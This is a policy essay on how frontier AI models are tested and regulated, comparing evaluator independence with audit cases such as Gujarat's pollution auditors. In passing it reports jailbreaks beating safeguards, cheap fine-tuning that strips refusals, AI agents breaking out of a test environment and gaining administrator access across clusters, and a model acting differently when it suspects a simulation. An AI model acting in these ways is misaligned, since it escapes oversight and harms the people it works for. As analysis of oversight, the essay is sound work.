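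Computing power is the easiest feature of a modification to measure. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights and someone fine-tunes it with two passes through 500 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a five-millionth of the threshold, and might remove most of the model's refusals. The Commission's rule is a reasonable way to decide who is responsible for a modified model, which is its purpose, but it would be a very poor way to decide when safety tests are needed.

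Product names don't reliably identify the underlying model either. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that OpenAI published a training data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Sol, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether Sol was a variant of Luna or a separate model.

The EU's Code of Practice is more sensible. It can require a developer to update its Model Report when extra tools, further training or more computing power during use materially undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. A regulator could go further and treat a change as material if it could plausibly have altered the decision that the test supported. Suppose officials accepted the model's safeguards in May on the understanding that it could exploit no more than twenty-eight of the forty flaws. Any change that might take it past twenty-eight would then be material,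 however little computing power the change uses. Weakening a filter would also be material, even if the model's score stayed at twenty-two.

The developer would need a quick screening test to run after each change, and forty flaws are too few. Chance alone could move a score from twenty-two to twenty-six out of forty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 55% to 65%, the developer would need to test each version on about 370 flaws. It should also compare each update with the last version that had a full test. If the trigger is a rise of five percentage points over the previous version, six updates that each add four points would raise the score by twenty-four points without setting it off.

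Screening won't help if the danger grows while the model stays the same, for instance because someone publishes a much better hacking tool. The regulator therefore still needs to repeat the full test from time to time. Under the Code, signatories should update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes regular assessments of each company as a whole, which could also cover research models that never reach customers. Arnold and Llerena point out that a fixed schedule also gives developers less reason to rush an assessment before a launch.

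Even frequent assessments can only check whether the company is prepared for an incident. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

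## Who does the evaluating, and who pays them

The people who know how to test a frontier model often depend on its developer for access or income. A government can avoid this by employing its own testers, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute, or by appointing outside experts for a particular evaluation, as the AI Act allows. It can also accredit private evaluators as competent and independent, and leave the checking to them. Otherwise, the developer chooses and pays the evaluator.

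| Who evaluates | Competence | Independence | Security | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | High if the agency can hire specialists | No stake in sales, but the government may want to use the model | Vetted staff and secure buildings | Officials can keep findings secret |
| Experts the government appoints | High, and the government can match them to the question | Depends on their other contracts | Someone has to check each expert's systems | Limited by duties to protect the developer's secrets |
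| Accredited private evaluators | Only as good as the accreditation standard | Weak if the developer picks from the list | Varies between firms | Depends on the accreditation rules |
| Evaluators the developer chooses and pays | Often high, because they get the most practice | Weakest, because the developer can go elsewhere next time | The developer sets the conditions | Set by contract, sometimes with a right to redact or veto |

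Accreditation seems like an obvious way to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. The best evidence on how well accreditation works comes from factories in India.

### Polluters who hired their own auditors

From 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify it for inaccurate reports.

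*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, but a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many of the auditors with the best reputations said they had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

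The researchers worked with the board on a randomised trial of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' measurements, typically about six days later, and the auditors didn't know in advance which ones. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

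In the control group, 29% of audit reports falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did. Even if every violator they reported was a real one, they caught only about one in eight. On that same assumption, by Bayes' rule, a clean report should have lowered a regulator's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to about 56%. The audits were signed by certified professionals but were almost worthless as evidence.

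Under the new system, false passes fell by 80%, to about 6% of reports. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more accurately at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which the summary gives as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The board later adopted random assignment and predetermined fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

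The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from the results which change mattered most. Random assignment without the repeat measurements might have produced independent but lazy auditors.

### More inspections, little less pollution

The same researchers tested the effect of having the board send its own inspectors more often. A randomly chosen group of plants received about 3.1 inspections a year, while the rest received 1.4. In the early results, the board cited the more frequently inspected plants for violations more than twice as often, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance.

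At first the researchers thought the inspections had little effect because any sanction was still several steps away. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues put more weight on which plants were inspected. The extra inspections were random, and they found fewer extreme violators than the ones the board chose. When it chose for itself, the board inspected half the plants less than once a year and might inspect the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, the board's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the board had poor information about the plants.

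An AI regulator has a handful of frontier developers to inspect rather than thousands of sites, but it still has to choose which models, versions and risks to examine. If it reran the same hacking benchmark after every minor update, it would be using its time much as the random inspectors did. It would probably learn more by following up an odd result in the company's records or a tip from an employee. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI developers. That channel could bring in such tips.

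Officials could also abuse this discretion to harass a company they dislike. Choosing a few inspections at random would limit the harm and show whether officials were missing anything by relying on hunches.

### What a regulator could copy from Gujarat

An AI evaluator that relies on a developer for its next invitation has a conflict of interest similar to that of an auditor in Gujarat, even if it takes no fee. But the evaluators that do most of the published work have not behaved like those auditors. Apollo Research declined to give Claude Opus 4.6 a formal assessment, and METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. Duflo and colleagues expected their reform to matter less at Gujarat's larger plants, where the auditors were mostly big non-profit institutions that had reputations to protect and needed the business less. METR is also a non-profit with a reputation to protect, so the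 Gujarat experiment may exaggerate how badly today's AI evaluators would behave. The experiment will become more relevant if compulsory audits attract firms that compete on price.

Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the trial could use. Christoph says the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier AI models is even thinner than the small EU unit that supervises those models. If only three teams can test for biological risk, and one of them helped build the developer's own test, choosing among them at random offers little protection.

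Central payment would be easier to copy. A government could charge each developer a levy, choose the evaluator and set the fee. The industry would still pay, but no company could reward an evaluator for a lenient report. Duflo and colleagues proposed this kind of charge for Gujarat, where the pollution board already billed plants for its own sampling. But a fixed fee gives an evaluator no reason to spend an extra week on elicitation, so the regulator would also need to check the quality of the work.

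Repeat checks are easier for AI in one respect, because a factory's emissions may change within six days while a saved copy of a model stays the same. But disagreements between evaluators are harder to interpret. Auditors and checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their readings suggested that the auditor had been careless or dishonest. If one team gets a model to exploit twenty-two flaws and another team gets it to exploit thirty-one, the second team may just have had a better idea.

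A regulator could avoid that problem with a positive control, a model in which it has hidden a dangerous ability for the evaluators to find. Duflo and colleagues discuss a similar idea from the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought this might be impractical in Gujarat, because it would have meant asking factories to pollute more. The UK institute showed that it is feasible with AI models when it trained models to sandbag and asked a team to identify them. A regulator that based accreditation on such a trial would learn much more about an evaluator than it could from degrees and certificates.

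The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Almost 10% of the plants had temporarily lost their water or electricity in the year before the study, so a bad report could be very expensive. A voluntary AI scheme with no penalty lacks this deterrent, however honest the evaluators are.

### Silicone and software

Two well-known cases show how delegated checking fails when the checker sees only what the company chooses to show.

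Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Its European safety certificate came from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm that PIP paid and that the authorities had accredited as a "notified body". TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the unapproved silicone before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors reviewed PIP's quality system but did not test the implants. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women had the implants. The EU later required notified bodies to make unannounced visits.

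Boeing's inspectors had much better access because they were Boeing employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to staff whom Boeing paid but who were authorised to act for the FAA. During development, Boeing made a flight-control system much more powerful, and some of the officials approving the aircraft didn't fully understand the change. The system relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

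The FAA is also the template for Amodei's proposed AI regulator. The agency delegated certification work to Boeing partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than its own staff did, and an AI regulator will be tempted to delegate for the same reason. A developer's employees can provide excellent evidence about a model, but the regulator needs enough in-house expertise to notice when that evidence is incomplete.

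### Evaluators the developer appoints

The EU's Code of Practice relies heavily on evaluators the developer appoints. For each systemic risk, a developer that signs the code must run its own tests and also arrange tests by independent outside evaluators. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security, and must agree to protect confidential information if necessary.

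A developer can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when it can show that its model is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already gone through the process. This saves effort on minor variants, but the developer makes the comparison, and it may not know about an ability that only the new model has. The second is when it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. Without outside tests, the developer in this second case has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

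Evaluators are scarce, so some exemption was probably unavoidable. But the exemption applies most easily to unusual risks that few outsiders know how to test, and a developer's own tests are also likely to be weakest for those risks.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under its law, SB 315, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor needs demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. That presumably rules out shareholdings, but the developer still pays the auditor's fee. Gujarat also had rules on auditors' competence and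 independence, but they did little good while plants could switch to a more lenient auditor.

The audits may also not involve testing the models. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes a review of the company's internal controls and of its "substantial compliance" with the law. Power criticised this kind of audit. An auditor could confirm that a developer follows its testing procedure without asking whether the tests would detect a dangerous model.

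The law does require the developer to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days, so other experts can look for such gaps, though how much they find will depend on the redactions.

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law calls for a profession that doesn't exist. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have spent decades developing these for company accounts, but nobody has yet settled them for frontier AI. The delay until 2028 is meant to allow time to build the expertise, roughly a year and a half according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If Illinois used some of that time to set up a central fund and assign the auditors itself, it could avoid repeating Gujarat's mistake.

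### How many people Brussels has

The AI Act uses notified bodies, like the one that certified PIP's implants, for some high-risk AI systems, but not for general-purpose models. The AI Office alone enforces the rules for those models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so enforcement depends heavily on whether the office has enough staff.

Press reports seem to disagree about this. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 people, while McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, describes a new team of 38. A Commission official gave Soares the clearest breakdown in July 2026:

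| Part of the AI Office | Staff |
|---|---|
| AI safety unit | 38 |
| Regulation and compliance unit | 34 |
| Whole office, across six teams | 145 |
| Extra posts proposed, subject to the 2027 budget | 38 |

The number 38 appears twice by coincidence, and McNeil's "additional 38 people" are almost certainly the proposed posts, which had no budget yet. Stan's 36 is probably a slightly different count of the safety unit. In June, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the unit employed over 40 people, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The gap between 38 and "over 40" might be due to departures or a different way of counting. These figures all put the safety unit at around 40 people, and a separate team of similar size handles compliance.

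Whether 40 staff are enough depends on the work they have to do. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people about eleven weeks. If half of the 38 did only such studies for 44 weeks a year, they could complete about thirty, or five for each of the six signatories that Soares names. But the unit also has to read reports, negotiate with lawyers and keep up with new models, and a team that is strong in cybersecurity can't assess pathogens. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

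The EU AI Office has had mixed results in recruiting. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the safety unit had attracted a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, one from Google and one from the UK's institute. At the time, the unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. Later New York Times reporting, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

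### Experts the Commission can appoint

The European Commission can fill some of the gaps with outside experts. It can draw on its sixty-member scientific panel, keep a standing list of other experts, or hire them through ordinary procurement. Under its July regulation, the Commission must judge an expert's independence by considering whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier appointments by the Commission.

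These are factors to weigh, so a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban would exclude many of the people with the most experience of frontier models, because even an unpaid evaluator normally signs an agreement to get access. The Commission will have to decide in each case whether knowledge of the developer's systems matters more than independence from the developer. It also makes sense to count earlier work for the Commission, because an expert who hopes for another appointment may be reluctant to report that the Office asked the wrong question.

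The independence rules cover an expert's past ties and the appointment itself but set no waiting period afterwards, so an expert could evaluate a developer in May and accept a job there in September. The regulation is stricter with outside advisers who see confidential files on a developer's behalf during a fine procedure. For three years after the investigation ends, they must report any job with that developer or with another company in the same markets. A similar rule for evaluators would be easy to add, though it might put off some good candidates.

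Developers can object to an expert's appointment, and the Commission can end it if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. That strict standard should stop developers from using objections to delay a test.

### The NSA as judge of its own standard

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, helps set the secret standard for which models the government should test, and then decides whether a model meets it. In its October 2026 article, the Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark is too hard to meet, a dangerous model might never qualify for testing, and only the people who designed the benchmark could notice.

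The federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These include MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and experience with government work on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

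The federation compares this proposal for AI with FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise it. Cloud companies normally hire and pay those assessors, so evaluators under the AI proposal would be more independent of industry than FedRAMP's.

The proposed centres would be less independent of the NSA, because it belongs to the Defense Department, which also sponsors several of them. A laboratory that gets most of its budget from the department might hesitate to call a benchmark from one of the department's agencies useless. The centres would still be clearly better than no outside check, especially if they could report disagreements to Congress.

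The government has published no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive new models early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The federation also objects to this. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria based on what a partner does. Keeping such criteria secret is hard to justify because they would reveal nothing about the tests.

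### What access puts at risk

If each site that holds a copy of a model's weights has an independent 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1% with one site and almost 10% with ten. The real figure could be higher, because a small evaluator is unlikely to guard its servers as well as Anthropic or Google does. For most purposes, evaluators should therefore work on the developer's machines, and the Commission should demand its own copy only when it needs to run something that the developer can't be trusted to host.

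Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier laboratories. This would keep the model weights in one place and give officials a close view of the work. She argues that access isn't enough, because developers also decide what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. She wants a public taxonomy that makes these choices visible. Officials who spend years among a developer's engineers might also come to share their assumptions about these questions. Rotating the teams, as Gujarat did with its audit firms, would help a little.

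Evaluators' secrets can also leak to developers. If an evaluator uses the same tests on several developers' models, all of those tests may be compromised when one developer reads its logs. The findings can be even more sensitive, since a full account of how testers got a model to explain a weapon would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Regulators need somewhere safe to keep such reports and a reason to publish a shorter version. Otherwise a government can cite a few sensitive pages to justify withholding the whole report.

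Testing agencies may also want to use the capabilities they find. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency's hacking expertise makes it well qualified to judge whether a model can break into networks. But the agency also breaks into foreign networks, so it could use a model that finds unknown security flaws as well as report the danger. If its testers found a valuable flaw in widely used software, the agency might prefer to keep it secret, while companies that use the software would want it fixed.

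A civilian institute has less of this conflict, but may have to borrow hackers from the intelligence services. A developer could reduce the risk by letting the agency use the model only for testing and only during the test period. In a voluntary scheme, the developer can at least try to negotiate those terms, although probably only the agency could tell whether it had kept to them.

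## What government testing has found and what it changed

Governments have tested far more frontier models before release than they have written about. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed about 40 such evaluations. It also said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit new models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Britain's institute had published performance tests of only two models when Raconteur, a business magazine, profiled it.

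The table covers the cases with enough public detail to compare. "Unknown" means the public accounts don't give the information. Most of what is known about fixes comes from the developers.

| Model and government tester | Access | Time allowed | Finding | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024; US and UK institutes | Queries to a pre-release version | "Limited period" | Skills near or somewhat above rivals'; known attacks usually got past the safeguards | No reported change |
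| o1, December 2024; US and UK institutes | Queries to a version with faults in its tool use | "Limited period" | Skills near rivals', but better at cryptography challenges | No reported change |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025; CAISI | Early access, then the released product | Unknown | Two security flaws | OpenAI fixed both within one business day |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025; UK institute | Prototype safeguards and versions without refusals | Ongoing work | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses | Some fixes and stronger filters |
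| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025; CAISI and UK institute | Prototype filters and unprotected versions | Ongoing work | Several ways past the filters | Patches, and a redesign of part of the safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026; UK institute | Unknown | Unknown | First model to finish a 32-step simulated attack | No reported change; Anthropic had already limited the release |
| GPT-5.5, 2026; UK institute | OpenAI supplied the harmful requests | At least six expert hours | A universal jailbreak | OpenAI updated the safeguards |
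| Fable 5, June 2026; US government and UK institute | The safeguards, before launch | Some weeks | No universal jailbreak | No reported change before launch |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026; CAISI | Unknown, with OpenAI's experts on hand | Unknown | Unknown | A limited release first, at the government's request |

### The two joint reports of 2024

The fullest public account of a government test is still one of the earliest, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and its British counterpart tested the model in October 2024. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it.

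The American team gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 13, and the best rival solved 14. The British team used 47 challenges of its own. The model solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, and the best rival solved 29%. Both teams also attacked the model's safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British team could routinely bypass them.

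Anthropic released the model anyway, and neither institute reported any change to it. The release is easier to defend because a model that can't do much harm doesn't need strong safeguards. This one scored well below human experts on most of the biology questions, although it sometimes beat them when it could use specialist software.

In the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. The institutes had tested only a few domains, for a limited time, and had usually spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would cost. They expected real users to find better techniques and more thorough ways past the safeguards.

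Two months later the same institutes tested OpenAI's o1, with help from specialists at the National Security Agency and three other American agencies. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, it solved 18 of the 40 American challenges, including three in cryptography that no rival model had solved. But the version the institutes received often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its output. The testers built workarounds and said a version better suited to using tools might score higher. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned these tests in one sentence and left out the results.

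Together, the two reports give a rough idea of how steady such scores are. The institutes compared o1 with the same four models they had compared with one another in the earlier Sonnet report. The best of the four solved 36% of the British apprentice-level challenges in the Sonnet report and 46% in the o1 report. On an American test of improving machine-learning programs, the best score among them fell from 57% to 49%.

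The institutes may have used newer versions of some models, changed the tasks or left a model out of one comparison. Chance probably explains some of the difference, since the institutes warn that small differences may not be meaningful. But a regulator that rejected any model solving more than 40% of the apprentice challenges would have approved all four models in the first report and rejected at least one in the second.

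### Fixes that companies credit to government testers

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and the British institute. These accounts are the best public evidence that government testers find flaws that developers then fix.

The clearest example from OpenAI is ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and browses the web for a user. CAISI found two security flaws that a skilled attacker could have exploited, while also tricking the model, to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute, which worked mainly on safeguards against biological misuse, sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering fixes and others to stronger filters.

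Anthropic described similar work on the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The government teams found several ways past them, including a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that one technique.

These cases do well on both parts of the test for assurance, because the testers found real weaknesses and the companies acted on them. The testers also had much more access than a customer would, including to prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models that didn't refuse requests. This supports the argument for giving evaluators deeper access.

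CAISI made its best-known discovery after deployment, by attacking an OpenAI product that customers were already using. OpenAI had given the team early access so that it could learn how the system worked. That access may have helped the team decide where to look, but the flaws were in the released product until the team found them.

No one can tell from a dozen reports how many weaknesses were left. A thorough team attacking a well-protected product might find as many as a hurried team attacking a poorly protected one. Readers could distinguish the two cases only if OpenAI published how much effort each discovery took and whether the later ones took longer.

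### The tests of Mythos and other models in 2026

The British institute's test result for Claude Mythos Preview was much more alarming than anything in the 2024 reports. According to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*, the institute judged in April that the model surpassed earlier frontier models. It was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

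A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the first attack isn't strong evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions had about an even chance of success per attempt, luck would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The result on the second attack is less likely to be luck. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so an official with only the April result would have underestimated the May version.

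The test doesn't seem to have changed the release, since Anthropic had decided on its own to withhold the model from the public. But the institute did confirm the company's reason, which was useful. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so outsiders had some grounds to suspect exaggeration.

In August the institute's staff also caught agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models taking unauthorised actions in its own laboratory, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra was harder to interpret because the model often treated the setting as a possible simulation.

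Developers vary in how much they disclose about such tests. In the introduction to the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it ran most of the evaluations itself and that outside evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions. It doesn't explain there what kind of result would stop a launch. When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named the British institute among the bodies with early access but didn't report any of the institute's findings.

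### Two releases that the American government held back

No government is publicly known to have delayed, restricted or stopped a release because of something its own testers had found beforehand. Two American cases in June 2026 come close, but in one, officials acted before publishing any finding, and in the other, they acted on someone else's finding.

GPT-5.6 was the first model restricted before its launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer it only to a few government-approved partners. The offices cited security concerns but were still building the framework for testing new models. OpenAI agreed but made clear that it disliked releasing models this way.

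OpenAI's own tests had put the flagship version, Sol, below the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol found the beginnings of an exploit for the Firefox and Chrome browsers but didn't produce a working one. OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to look for weaknesses, equivalent to running a thousand chips for 29 days.

CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. Such contact can help testers use a model properly, but it also gives the company a chance to explain away a bad result before anyone records it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source said on 7 July that OpenAI had approval for a public launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. OpenAI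 released the model on 9 July.

Neither side has published what CAISI found. If officials won't admit they approved the release, they also can't say what result would have led them to oppose it. It is also unclear how much the testing delayed the release. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, attributes the postponement to the government's concerns. But Fortune reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before launch, about as long as the limited release lasted, so OpenAI might have used some of that time anyway.

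On 8 July, the day between the reported green light and the launch, agents running partly on Sol began breaking out of OpenAI's test environment on their way to Hugging Face. Another model did most of the damage, so the breakout doesn't prove CAISI's tests were poor, but nobody outside knows whether CAISI had looked for this kind of behaviour.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the US government, the British institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. The company couldn't immediately check every user's nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone.

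*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) relayed early reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic later traced the order to the report by Amazon's researchers. A list of government discoveries compiled in mid-June might therefore have wrongly credited officials with this finding.

Anthropic argues that the discovery was also minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could write the one exploit in Amazon's report. If so, officials could have learned this before issuing the order by testing older models on the same code. They may have had other evidence, but Anthropic says their letter gave no details.

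The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* offers a better argument for the order. Anthropic had judged the version without these safeguards too risky for the public, so an easy way to bypass them could have seriously threatened national security. The argument depends on how much the bypass let users do. Amazon's technique worked for one narrow kind of task, but officials had to decide before they could be sure that nobody would extend it to others.

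Anthropic changed the product in response to the order by adding its new filter. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the commerce secretary confirmed the end of the controls. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working beside the testers. The order, the government's strongest intervention so far, therefore led to more testing, although it had not been prompted by testing.

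### How long testers get

The table's column for time allowed has the most gaps, although readers need that information to judge a clean result. US AISI and UK AISI never said how long their "limited period" with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted, and they spent part of it preparing. They ran trial versions on practice tasks, looked for faults that might be holding the model back, and adjusted their prompts and software before running the full tests. They still found a few bugs when they reviewed the results.

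Suppose a weakness takes an average of 100 hours of expert work to find, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour. Two testers working eight-hour days for three days have a 38% chance of finding it. Over 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, they have a 97% chance. Finding nothing in the shorter test would be much weaker evidence that the weakness is absent, but a system card might describe both tests with the same sentence.

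The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible for tests it had already designed, but less plausible for a tester still looking for the right attack. The report covered outside testers in general, so it doesn't show how long governments had.

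The thirty-day window in the American order would be a real improvement if testers regularly got all of it.

### Releases without the expected test

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the British institute, reportedly the first time a developer had done this with a major model. American testers did have access. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, apparently also without a British test (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House had asked for American reviewers to go first. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), although the institute had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier.

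An American test doesn't fully replace a British one. Miles Brundage, whose work on auditing was discussed earlier, says the British institute has more capacity than CAISI. It has also published more of its findings recently. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. If only CAISI tests a model, people outside the government may learn almost nothing from the test, even if the government learns nearly as much as before.

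### The results that nobody sees

Most of what the public knows about fixes comes from companies, which have more reason to announce a fix than a dispute with testers. Suppose government testers report twenty weaknesses, and a company fixes five and dismisses fifteen. If it publishes four of the fixes and one of the disputes, it will appear to have acted on four out of five findings when it acted on one in four, without publishing anything false. The Fable 5 dispute became public mainly because Anthropic had to explain to its customers why the model was no longer available.

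Secrecy could bias the record in the other direction. If a developer quietly delayed or weakened a model because of a classified finding, the testers deserve more credit than they get. Officials with clearance may know of such cases but can't use them to persuade the public, and the lack of public cases doesn't prove that there are none.

Even a complete record of findings wouldn't show what the tests had changed. When CAISI finds a flaw and OpenAI fixes it, nobody observes what would have happened without CAISI. The test prevented much harm if a criminal would otherwise have used the flaw for a year, but not if OpenAI's own staff would have found it a week later or a paid bug hunter would have reported it.

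The researchers in Gujarat could answer this kind of question because they had hundreds of factories and assigned the new audits at random. Frontier developers release only a few models a year, and those models differ in too many ways for a similar experiment. The models that the British institute did not test are the closest thing to a comparison group. If outsiders found no more serious flaws in Mythos 5.1 than in models the institute had tested, that would be some evidence that the institute's tests added little. But American officials had tested Mythos 5.1, few people can use it, and three months is a short time for finding flaws.

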